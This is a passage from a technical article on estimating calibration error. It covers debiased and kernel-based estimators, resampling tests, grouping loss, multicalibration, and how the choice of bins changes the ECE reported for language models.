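$$\mathbb{E}\,(a-c)^2 = (q-c)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}.$$

The second term is chance error. The evaluator does not know $q$, but $a(1-a)/(n-1)$ has exactly the right average, so subtracting it gives an unbiased estimate of the true squared gap. The debiased estimator adds up these corrected gaps, weighted by bin size:

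$$\text{Debiased squared error} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\left[(a_m-c_m)^2 - \frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m-1}\right].$$

The correction comes from meteorology. Kumar and colleagues proved that it also reduces the data needed to estimate the squared error to within half its true value. The uncorrected estimator needs a number of answers roughly proportional to the number of bins, while the debiased one needs a number proportional to the square root of the number of bins. They also drew repeated samples from 7,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images and compared both estimates with the error on the full set. The debiased estimates were much closer, especially with small samples or many bins.

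The proof assumes that the model gives a limited set of confidences, each reasonably often. If the evaluator has binned continuous confidences, the correction removes the chance error but not the cancellation inside bins. The corrected estimate would average zero for both models A and B in the previous section, although one is perfectly calibrated and the other has errors of 0.10 in both directions in every bin.

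The estimate can also be negative, as it is for the twelve answers. Their mean squared gap with three bins is 0.028, but the correction is 0.0625. A negative value means the observed gaps are smaller than chance alone would typically produce. Evaluators who want an error on the original scale must set negative values to zero and take a square root, which brings back some bias.

Roelofs and colleagues compared the debiased estimator with their sweep, using equal-mass bins for both. The sweep's average absolute bias was about 31% lower on simulated data resembling the outputs of real image classifiers, but the debiased estimator was less biased on simulated models with perfect calibration. An evaluator who expects a model to be nearly calibrated therefore has reason to prefer the debiased estimator.

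### Replacing bins with a curve

Bins treat two answers at 0.699 and 0.701 as unrelated if an edge separates them. A kernel avoids such edges by giving nearby answers more weight and distant ones less. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, use this idea for a measure called SmoothECE. At each point $t$ between 0 and 1, they add up the differences between correctness and confidence, weighted by a bell curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$ centered on $t$. The error at that width is

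$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\right| dt .$$

The part of the bell curve that would extend below 0 or above 1 is reflected back inside.

SmoothECE sets the kernel width $\sigma$ from the measured error, so the evaluator doesn't have to make a choice as arbitrary as the number of bins. The measured error never rises as $\sigma$ grows, so the two are equal at exactly one value, which is the SmoothECE. The kernel is therefore wider for models with larger errors. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that another measure with the same name uses a fixed width of 0.01, chosen by grid search.

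In effect, SmoothECE assumes that errors of opposite sign may cancel if they occur at confidences that differ by less than the reported error. This prevents tiny changes in confidence from causing large jumps in the score. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE is at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers at 0.499 and 0.501, where the ECE was 0.499, SmoothECE is at most 0.063. However, the bounds are loose, so a SmoothECE of 0.05 is compatible with any distance from 0.0006 to 0.10.

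SmoothECE is also subject to chance error. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, the normal approximation used earlier gives an expected SmoothECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 answers, nearly the same as ten-bin ECE. Halving the chance error in SmoothECE takes eight times as many answers, because the kernel narrows as the error falls.

How the kernel's width is set matters. Roelofs and colleagues tested an older kernel estimator that sets its width by a rule of thumb. It had the least bias of all their estimators on perfectly calibrated models but by far the most on realistic ones. Błasiok and Nakkiran add that a kernel is unnecessary if a forecaster uses only a few values. Their example is a set of Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%, for which they consider one bin per value reasonable.

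Isotonic regression also fits a curve without preset bins. As Błasiok and Nakkiran note, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan used it for reliability diagrams in 2021. The method finds the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes in squared error. To compute this function, an evaluator starts with each answer as its own group and merges neighboring groups whenever accuracy falls from one to the next. The twelve answers end up in groups of 1, 3, 5 and 3, with accuracies of 0, 1/3, 3/5 and 1.

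Like the sweep, this method assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Suppose accuracy is 0.8 at a confidence of 0.6 but 0.6 at a confidence of 0.8, with equal numbers of answers at each. The fitted curve is flat at 0.7, so it shows gaps of 0.1 where the true gaps are 0.2. The ends of the curve are also unreliable in small samples, because the method assigns an accuracy of exactly 0 to any wrong answers at the very bottom of the list and exactly 1 to any right answers at the very top.

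### Adding up the gaps in order

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, avoid estimating accuracy at each confidence altogether. They sort the answers by confidence and keep a running total of the differences:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-p_i), \qquad C_0 = 0 .$$

On a plot of $C_k$ against $k/N$, the slope over any stretch is accuracy minus confidence for the answers in that stretch. Overconfidence makes the line fall, underconfidence makes it rise and good calibration keeps it roughly flat. The plot can be summarized by the line's largest distance from zero or by its range, the highest value minus the lowest. The range equals the largest total gap over any unbroken stretch of confidences. For the twelve answers, the highest value is 0.11/12 and the lowest is −1.58/12, so the range is 1.69/12, or 0.141.

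The chance error of these summaries does not depend on any bins. For a perfectly calibrated model and a large sample, the range averages about 1.60 times

$$\sigma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)} .$$

With 1,000 answers at confidences near 0.7, that is about 0.023. The same model's expected ECE is 0.037 with ten bins and 0.116 with a hundred.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues compared the two approaches on an image classifier's outputs for the ImageNet training set. The binned errors were fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins when computed on all 1.28 million images, but varied enormously when computed on the 1,300 or so images of a single class. Their binned error differs from the ECE defined earlier because it weights each gap by the bin's width instead of its number of answers, but noise in bins with few answers affects both.

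The range can miss errors that alternate in sign. If a model is overconfident by 0.10 on the lowest tenth of its answers, underconfident by 0.10 on the next tenth, and so on in alternation, its true ECE is 0.10, but the running total keeps returning to zero and its range is only 0.01. With 1,000 answers, that is less than the range expected from chance. The measure works best when errors have the same sign over a wide span of confidences, as they do in a model that is overconfident nearly everywhere. Tied confidences also need an ordering rule, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put them in random order.

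### Testing whether the error exceeds chance

All these estimators can give a nonzero result for a calibrated model, so an evaluator needs to know how large a result chance would produce. A resampling test answers this by simulation:

1. Keep the model's confidences and the estimator, including any rule for choosing bins.
2. Mark each answer right at random, with a probability equal to its confidence, and wrong otherwise.
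3. Compute the calibration error of this artificial data set.
4. Repeat many times and find the share of artificial errors at least as large as the real one.

That share is the p-value, and a small one means that a calibrated model would rarely produce an error that large. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) similarly uses simulated outcomes to draw bands around a reliability diagram that show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance.

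For the twelve answers, the simulated ECE with ten equal-width bins would average 0.240, with a standard deviation of 0.069, so the observed 0.267 is unremarkable. The model may still be miscalibrated, because a test on twelve answers would miss all but the most extreme calibration errors. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, tests using the sweep missed real miscalibration less often than tests using equal-width bins, particularly with fewer than 10,000 answers.

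Many papers report a bootstrap interval for the ECE. The evaluator resamples the answers with replacement, computes the ECE of each new sample and reports the middle 95% of the results. The original data already contain gaps between confidence and accuracy that arose by chance, and resampling adds more noise. The bootstrap values are therefore centered above the original estimate, which is itself too high on average.

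Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at confidences near 0.7, and an evaluator sorts them into ten bins. The expected measured ECE is 0.037, but the bootstrap values average about 0.052, and a typical interval runs from 0.03 to 0.07, which excludes the true value of zero. An ordinary interval for the ECE will almost never include zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of miscalibration.

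Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, measured the ECE of three versions of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The original model had an ECE of 0.097 (interval 0.075 to 0.126), and a version trained to agree with wrong answers had an ECE of 0.103 (interval 0.082 to 0.135). As expected, both intervals extend further above the estimate than below it.

With the study's 11 equal-mass bins, a calibrated model would have an ECE of at most about 0.042 by chance. Both models are therefore probably miscalibrated. Sahoo used a permutation test to check whether the training made the miscalibration worse, and the difference of 0.006 between the models was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

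### The case for and against proper scores

One way to avoid all these difficulties is to replace calibration error with a proper score such as the Brier score, for which reporting the true probability is the best strategy. The Brier score is an average over answers, so it has no bins, no finite-sample bias and no jumps. If a calibrated model with informative confidences instead gave every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, its Brier score would get worse while its true ECE stayed at zero.

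The objection to proper scores is that they measure calibration together with other things. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Their Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.24, so the first model has the better (lower) score even though it is overconfident by 10 percentage points and the second is perfectly calibrated. That ranking may be right for choosing a model to use, but it is wrong for deciding which model's confidence to take at face value. Nixon and colleagues add that developers already train networks on proper scores and still often get miscalibrated models.

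Splitting the Brier score into a calibration term and a refinement term, as in the opening section, does not avoid the original problem. The calibration term depends on the accuracy at each confidence level, and estimating that accuracy requires bins or one of the substitutes above.

If an evaluator recalibrates a model by a one-to-one change of its confidences, answers that shared a confidence before still share one afterwards, so the refinement term of the Brier score stays the same. The change in the Brier score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the change in squared calibration error. This estimate requires no bins, but it does not show how much calibration error remains.

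Some scores also reward the choice of answer. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "confidence loss" that subtracts 1 for a right answer and adds the squared difference between confidence and correctness. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the best confidence is $q$ and the expected loss is then $-q^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. The paper reports the Brier score and the ECE side by side for language models, so readers can see whether the two improve together.

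*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues for showing calibration in the same diagram as sharpness, a measure of how informative the confidences are. In its comparison, SmoothECE plots exposed the problems of one recalibration method but made it hard to choose between two others, because the plots left out sharpness.

Some studies measure only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) evaluates language models that process audio by AUROC and by how much accuracy improves when the least certain answers are rejected. Both measures depend only on the order of the confidences. If a model's confidences all moved from the range 0.4 to 0.6 into the range 0.94 to 0.96 and kept their order, neither score would change.

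### What language model studies have adopted

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use SmoothECE to measure the calibration of language models. They sample several responses to each question, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning each disrupted calibration. With few samples per question, the confidence can take only a few values, and Błasiok and Nakkiran consider one bin per value reasonable in that case.

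*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) uses the monotone sweep to measure the calibration of 30 open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and reports that instruction tuning significantly worsened it. The sweep sets the number of bins separately for each set of answers, so a model and its instruction-tuned version can have different numbers of bins on the same test. The question sets range from 421 to more than 14,000 questions, and on the smallest, a chance dip in accuracy can easily stop the sweep early.

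Sahoo sets the number of equal-mass bins by Sturges' rule, which rounds $\log_2 N + 1$ up to a whole number and gives 11 for 1,000 answers. This fixes the number in advance, so every model on the same test gets the same number of bins. But the rule doesn't account for how accuracy varies with confidence, so it doesn't protect against cancellation.

In Kim and Kang's comparison of estimators on language model outputs, the choice of estimator changed the result by at most 0.027. That is small compared with the effect of the prompt, but more than four times the 0.006 difference between Sahoo's original and retrained models.

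## Why pooling different questions can hide or create miscalibration

Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question, and is right on 90% of history questions and 70% of algebra questions. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero. But the ECE within each subject is 0.10, because the model is underconfident by that much in history and overconfident by that much in algebra. The numbers are invented, but *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) uses the same two subjects to explain how a language model can look well calibrated on a broad test and still be miscalibrated on its parts. Changing the bins or the estimator would not reveal the problem, because all the answers have the same confidence.

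The pooled result also depends on the mix of questions. If a share $w$ of the test is algebra, then

$$\text{Overconfidence} = 0.8 - \bigl[0.7w + 0.9(1-w)\bigr] = 0.2w - 0.1 .$$

When algebra makes up 80% of the questions, accuracy is 74% and the model is overconfident by 0.06. When algebra makes up 20%, the model is underconfident by 0.06. Two evaluators could therefore publish opposite findings about the same model without either making a mistake. In this sense, the choice of questions can create overconfidence as well as hide it.

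### Pooled error is at most the average group error

Pooling cannot create miscalibration out of groups that are each calibrated. To see why, divide the test into groups that do not overlap, with $N_g$ questions in group $g$, and use the same bins for all of them. Let $S_{m,g}$ be the surplus of confidence (total confidence minus the number of right answers) for group $g$ in bin $m$. The ECE of one group is $\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_m |S_{m,g}|$, so

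$$\text{pooled ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \Bigl|\sum_g S_{m,g}\Bigr| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \sum_g |S_{m,g}| = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\text{ECE}_g .$$

The pooled ECE is therefore at most the average of the group ECEs, weighted by group size. This follows from the triangle inequality, as did the earlier result that merging bins never raises the ECE.

The pooled ECE equals the average group ECE when no bin contains both an overconfident group and an underconfident one. Pooling subjects therefore hides no miscalibration if a model is overconfident in every subject at every level of confidence. When a bin contains both kinds of group, pooling hides twice the smaller of the bin's total surplus and total shortfall, divided by the total number of questions. With 100 questions in each subject, algebra has a surplus of 10 and history a shortfall of 10, so pooling hides 2 × 10/200 = 0.10. With 160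 algebra questions and 40 history questions, the surplus is 16 and the shortfall is 4, so pooling hides 2 × 4/200 = 0.04, which is the difference between the average group ECE of 0.10 and the pooled ECE of 0.06.

Errors in different subjects cancel only if the answers fall in the same bin. Suppose the model instead stated 75% confidence in history and 85% in algebra, with the same accuracies as before. Ten equal-width bins would separate the two subjects, and the pooled ECE would be 0.15, the same as in each subject. Two bins split at 0.5 would put all the answers in one bin, and the pooled ECE would be zero.

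The inequality can fail if each group gets its own equal-mass bins, because a group's own bins may combine opposite errors that the pooled bins separate. It can also fail if the average across groups is unweighted. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) defines a "multi-domain ECE" that weights every group equally, whatever its size. If a model is overconfident by 0.20 on one group of 900 questions and calibrated on another group of 100 that fall in different bins, the pooled ECE is 0.18 but the multi-domain ECE is 0.10.

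The inequality holds for the squared RMS error but not for the RMS error itself, which can be larger for the pooled questions than the average across groups. If two groups of equal size fall in different bins, and one is calibrated while the other is overconfident by 0.20, the average of their RMS errors is 0.10, but the pooled RMS error is 0.14.

### Small groups look worse by chance

The inequality follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for chance errors as well as real ones. A pooled ECE below the group ECEs therefore does not prove that real errors cancel. As calculated earlier, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 0.7 has an expected ten-bin ECE of about 0.01 on 14,000 questions. If an evaluator divides those questions at random into 56 groups of 250, the expected ECE in each group is about 0.07.

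In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) use the term "folding" for the way chance inflates absolute gaps. They warn that folding can make small groups, such as under-represented patients, look more miscalibrated than larger groups with the same true error.

*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) shows on real data that sample size alone can change measured calibration. It compared a test set of light-skinned patients with a random subset of that set, equal in size to the dark-skinned test set. Most calibration measures differed significantly between the full set and the subset. When the light-skinned and dark-skinned sets were the same size, the measures did not differ significantly between them. However, smaller samples also make real differences harder to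 detect, so a difference that disappears when the sizes are matched was not necessarily an artifact.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured the calibration of a decision model called Laya on 1,065 items. The pooled ECE was 0.073, but the unweighted average over decision types was 0.143. Some of this difference probably reflects real cancellation, because the largest type, with 681 items, was underconfident by 0.05 and another was overconfident by 0.22. But some of it may be due to chance, because the unweighted average gives a type with only 25 items as much weight as the largest. With ten bins, a calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.2 on 25 items by chance alone if its confidences were spread over all the bins.

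Signed gaps are better evidence of cancellation because they don't take the absolute value of the error. With 100 questions per subject, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.03 in history and 0.046 in algebra. A gap of −0.10 in history would be more than three standard errors from zero, and a gap of 0.10 in algebra more than two, so chance would be unlikely to explain both. An evaluator can also shuffle the subject labels many times and check whether the real subjects have a higher average ECE than random groups of the same sizes.

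An evaluator who examines many groups and reports the worst is more likely to report a large gap that arose by chance. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system that predicts whether a language model agent will succeed or fail at a task. After a correction for base rates, the pooled gaps were 0.017 for success and 0.042 for failure, while three of the worst subsets had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142. Those three values probably overstate the true gaps somewhat, because they were among the largest of many.

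### Where the hidden error goes

The errors that cancel in the ECE do not disappear from the Brier score. The opening section split that score into miscalibration and refinement. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, split refinement further. Let $p$ be the confidence, $y$ the correctness, $a_p$ the accuracy among all answers at that confidence, and $q$ the true chance that the model answers a particular question correctly. With averages over the population of questions,

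$$\underbrace{\text{mean of }(p-y)^2}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\text{mean of }(p-a_p)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\text{mean of }(a_p-q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\text{mean of }q(1-q)}_{\text{irreducible loss}} .$$

The grouping loss is the variance of $q$ among questions with the same confidence, averaged over all confidence levels. At each confidence level, the mean of $q$ is $a_p$, so the mean of $q(1-q)$ is $a_p(1-a_p)$ minus the variance of $q$. Averaging over all levels then gives a refinement term equal to the irreducible loss plus the grouping loss.

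In the example with equal numbers of questions, suppose every history question has a chance of 0.9 and every algebra question a chance of 0.7. The calibration loss is zero because confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.8. The grouping loss is ½(0.8 − 0.9)² + ½(0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. The irreducible loss is ½(0.09) + ½(0.21) = 0.15, and the total is 0.16. (Kull and Flach add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every term, so their version of the grouping loss would be 0.02.)

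| Share of algebra | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0036 | 0.0064 | 0.114 | 0.124 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| 80% | 0.0036 | 0.0064 | 0.186 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.220 |

The calibration and grouping losses add up to 0.01 in every row, because the confidence is always 0.10 away from the question's true chance. Changing the mix of questions only moves this error between the two losses, and a calibration measure detects only the calibration loss.

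Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) point out in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that recalibration cannot remove the grouping loss if it uses only the confidence. On the test with 80% algebra, the best correction replaces every 80% confidence with 74%. The calibration loss falls to zero, but the grouping loss remains 0.0064. The correction reduces overconfidence in algebra from 0.10 to 0.04 but increases underconfidence in history from 0.10 to 0.16. Removing the grouping loss requires different confidences for the two subjects.

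An evaluator usually cannot observe $q$, but can measure accuracy within groups. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) proved that, however the questions are grouped, the variation in accuracy between groups at a given confidence is a lower bound on the grouping loss. If half the algebra questions were equations with a 0.9 chance of a correct answer and half were proofs with a 0.5 chance, algebra accuracy would still be 70%. Comparing the two subjects would still give a grouping loss of 0.01, but the true value would be 0.03.

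Binning can inflate the estimate of grouping loss. In the original example, a model that stated 90% in history and 70% in algebra would be perfectly calibrated and have no grouping loss. But a bin from 0.65 to 0.95 would contain both subjects, and the difference in their accuracies would look like a grouping loss of 0.01. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate how much binning adds and subtract it.

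### Calibration within every group

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stricter standard called multicalibration. They were concerned with algorithms that predict outcomes for people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and that may be accurate on average but wrong about part of a disadvantaged group. For questions, the definition starts with a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups and a tolerance $\alpha$. A model is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if, for every group $G$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every confidence $v$,

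$$\bigl|\,\text{mean of } q \text{ over questions in } G \text{ with confidence } v \;-\; v\,\bigr| \le \alpha .$$

The full definition also lets the evaluator exclude up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group, so that a few rarely used confidence levels do not determine the result. The model in the example is perfectly calibrated on the equal mix, but it is not $\alpha$-multicalibrated on history and algebra for any $\alpha$ below 0.10.

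The groups may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question that is both about mathematics and at high-school level. Calibration on overlapping groups does not guarantee calibration on their intersections. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question and is overconfident by 0.10 on multiple-choice history and written algebra, but underconfident by 0.10 on written history and multiple-choice algebra. If the four sets are equal in size, the model is calibrated on each subject and each format, yet miscalibrated on every combination of the two. Multicalibration would detect this only if $\mathcal{C}$ included the combinations.

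The evaluator must also be able to identify a group without knowing which answers were right. Accuracy is always zero among "the questions this model got wrong", so any model looks overconfident there. If an auditor looks at the outcomes and then finds a set that did better than predicted, the predictor may have missed something about that set, or its members may have been lucky. For this reason, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit $\mathcal{C}$ to sufficiently large groups that a computation of limited complexity can identify from the available data.

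### When every question is its own group

If the evaluator keeps dividing the groups, each one eventually contains a single question. A model calibrated on every group then has confidence equal to $q$ on every question, so its calibration loss and grouping loss are both zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that protecting every possible subgroup would require essentially perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample.

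The meaning of $q$ for a single question is also unclear. Detommaso and colleagues observe that once the question and answer are fixed, the answer's "probability" of being right may be 1 or 0, because it is either right or wrong. A model that met this standard would state 100% on every right answer and 0% on every wrong one. If the model's answers vary between attempts, the share of right answers gives the question a probability between 0 and 1, but that probability describes the attempts as a whole, not any particular answer. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that, in general, the irreducible loss depends on what the observer knows. In the example, someone who knows only the subject would count 0.15 of the Brier score as irreducible, while someone who knows the answer key would count none of it.

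With one answer per group, the average group ECE is the mean of $|p_i - y_i|$, which no longer measures calibration. For the model that always states 80%, it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, compared with 0.10 when questions are grouped by subject and zero when they are pooled. A model that states the true chances of 90% and 70% scores only slightly better, at 0.30. A model with the same accuracy that always states 100% scores best, at 0.20, although it is overconfident in both subjects. Finer groups therefore reveal more only if each group has enough questions to estimate its accuracy.

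### What a pooled result promises

Pooled calibration is a real and useful property for a stated mix of questions. If a company receives equal numbers of history and algebra questions and sees only the model's stated confidence of 80%, it can expect about 200 wrong answers in every 1,000, which is enough to decide how many people to hire to correct errors. Dividing the test by subject still pools different questions, because a result for algebra combines equations with proofs. An objection to pooling itself would therefore apply to every calibration measurement that covers more than one question.

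Pooled results can mislead users because few of them ask the test's mix of questions. Li and colleagues argue that someone using a language model at a given moment is more likely to ask about one subject, such as abstract algebra, than about the range of subjects in a broad benchmark. In the example, a student who asks only about algebra gets 30% wrong answers instead of the 20% implied by the model's confidence. A historian gets 10% and may waste time checking answers that are more reliable than they appear. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument about a diagnostic model used in 20 hospitals, where each hospital needs the model's confidence to be reliable for its own patients.

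Calibration within each group protects users who ask a different mix of questions. At any confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy on a new mix is a weighted average of the groups' gaps, so if no group's gap exceeds $\alpha$, the mix's gap doesn't either. Conversely, a model calibrated on every possible mix must be calibrated in each group, because a mix can consist entirely of one group.

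This guarantee assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same within each group, so it would fail if a user's algebra questions were harder than those on the test. *HappyMap* (2023) describes a more general result by Kim and colleagues, in which multicalibration over a suitable collection of weighting functions lets some estimates carry over to populations unseen in training. This result also assumes that the relationship between the inputs and the outcome does not change. The evidence is weaker for entirely new kinds of questions. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) found that tuning models to be calibrated on several domains at once improved their performance on unseen ones, but its proof covers only linear models with unlimited data.

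A benchmark that publishes signed gaps for each group and confidence level lets users calculate the gap for their own mix of questions. Someone whose questions are 30% algebra and 70% history can calculate 0.3 × 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.10 = −0.04, and expect the model to be slightly underconfident. They could not calculate this from the pooled ECE of zero.

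## The same model outputs scored under different bins

When an evaluator scores the same answers twice with different bins, any change in the ECE comes from the bins, because the model, questions and confidences stay fixed. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 include this check on language models.

### Current conventions

Ten equal-width bins are the usual choice. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, uses them "as is standard". *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) uses ten bins for the stated confidence of models that process images as well as text, and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses ten for confidences supplied by trained companion models. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025), which studies calibration in more than 100 languages, and *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which studies the scales on which models state confidence, also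 use ten. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) adds an eleventh bin for answers given exactly 100% confidence.

| Study | Bins for the main ECE | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| *STEER-ME* | 10 equal-width | Users can change the number |
| *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* | 10 | Omits unattempted questions on factuality tests |
| *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* | 10 equal-width | Omits answers without a valid confidence |
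| Michael and colleagues | 10 equal-width, plus one for exactly 100% | |
| Dai and Wang | 10 equal-width | Also 15 and 20 bins, and equal-mass bins |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 equal-width | Also 5, 15, 20 and 25 bins |
| *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* | 10 equal-width | Also 5, 15 and 20 bins, and equal-mass bins |
| Kong and colleagues | 10 equal-width | Also 15 bins, the cube root of the sample size, equal-mass bins and SmoothECE |
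| Sahoo | Equal-mass, number set by sample size | 11 bins for 1,000 questions |

Two studies that both use ten equal-width bins can put the same answers in different bins, because a confidence of exactly 0.9 lies on the edge between two bins. Suppose a model states 90%, 95% and 100% confidence on 100 answers each, and gets 96 of each 100 right. The expected number of correct answers minus the actual number is −6 at 90%, −1 at 95% and 4 at 100%.

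| Edge rule | Values that share a bin | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Each bin includes its upper edge | 95% and 100% | 0.030 |
| Each bin includes its lower edge, and the last also includes 100% | 90%, 95% and 100% | 0.010 |
| Each bin includes its lower edge, and 100% has its own bin | 90% and 95% | 0.037 |

Whether a bin includes its upper or lower edge matters for stated confidences, which often fall exactly on an edge, but hardly matters for token probabilities, which seldom do. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* includes the upper edge in each bin. In the paper by Michael and colleagues, the ECE formula includes the upper edge but the caption of the reliability diagrams includes the lower one, so a reader cannot tell which bin holds answers with a stated confidence of exactly 90%.

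### Stated confidence clusters on a few numbers

Dai and Wang asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its stated confidences. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values.

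The table shows how much of the error comes from each model's most frequent value. This contribution is the share of answers at that value multiplied by the gap between the value and the accuracy of those answers. All figures are averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Most frequent value | Share of answers | Accuracy at that value | Contribution | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
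| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 0.16 | 0.17 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the value 100 contributes 0.684 × (1.00 − 0.79) = 0.144, which is almost all of the ECE. It also accounts for most of the ECE within each dataset, contributing 0.11 of 0.14 on MMLU, 0.15 of 0.17 on GSM8K and 0.17 of 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

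The choice of bins can change this result only slightly. Answers at 100 always fall in the top bin, where only underconfident answers could offset them. With ten or more equal-width bins, the underconfident answers would have confidences of at least 0.9, so they could be underconfident by at most 0.1. They also make up at most 31.6% of the total, so the offset is at most 0.032 and the ECE is at least 0.11. For GPT-5.2, the most frequent value contributes only about half of the ECE, so the choice of bins could matter more.

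The confidences cluster mostly on round numbers. On the standard scale, 89% to 97% of them were multiples of five. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, 58% to 68% of the confidences were still multiples of five, although only 7 of those 36 numbers are. Sampling tokens more randomly did not remove the pattern either. These results fit Dai and Wang's suggestion that models favor numbers that are common in their training text, but do not establish it.

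Not every model rounds its confidence on every task. Michael and colleagues had eleven models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The share of rounded confidences ranged from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100% for four other models. Models may be more likely to calculate a probability for a question about life expectancy than for a trivia question.

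### GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick re-scored

Dai and Wang re-scored two models on MMLU. They also tested a scale from 0 to 20 and divided the stated numbers by 20 to compare them with the standard scale.

| Model and scale | 10 equal-width | 15 equal-width | 20 equal-width | 10 equal-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
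| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

On the standard scale, GPT-5.2's ECE is 24% higher with twenty bins than with ten, though the paper's text reports a difference of up to about 13%. Twenty bins split each of the ten in half, so the increase of 0.020 is error that canceled out within the ten wider bins. Per 1,000 answers, about ten more correct answers than expected from the model's confidence in some halves offset about ten fewer than expected in others. Some of this may be due to chance.

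The change to equal-mass bins has a larger effect. It lowers the ECE on the standard scale by 0.031 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.037 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. With ten bins, it also shrinks the 0–20 scale's advantage in ECE from about 0.03 to 0.003 for both models. The 0–20 scale still has the lower error under every rule, as Dai and Wang emphasize, but a difference of 0.003 on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. Their main argument for the 0–20 scale is based on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which they measure without these bins.

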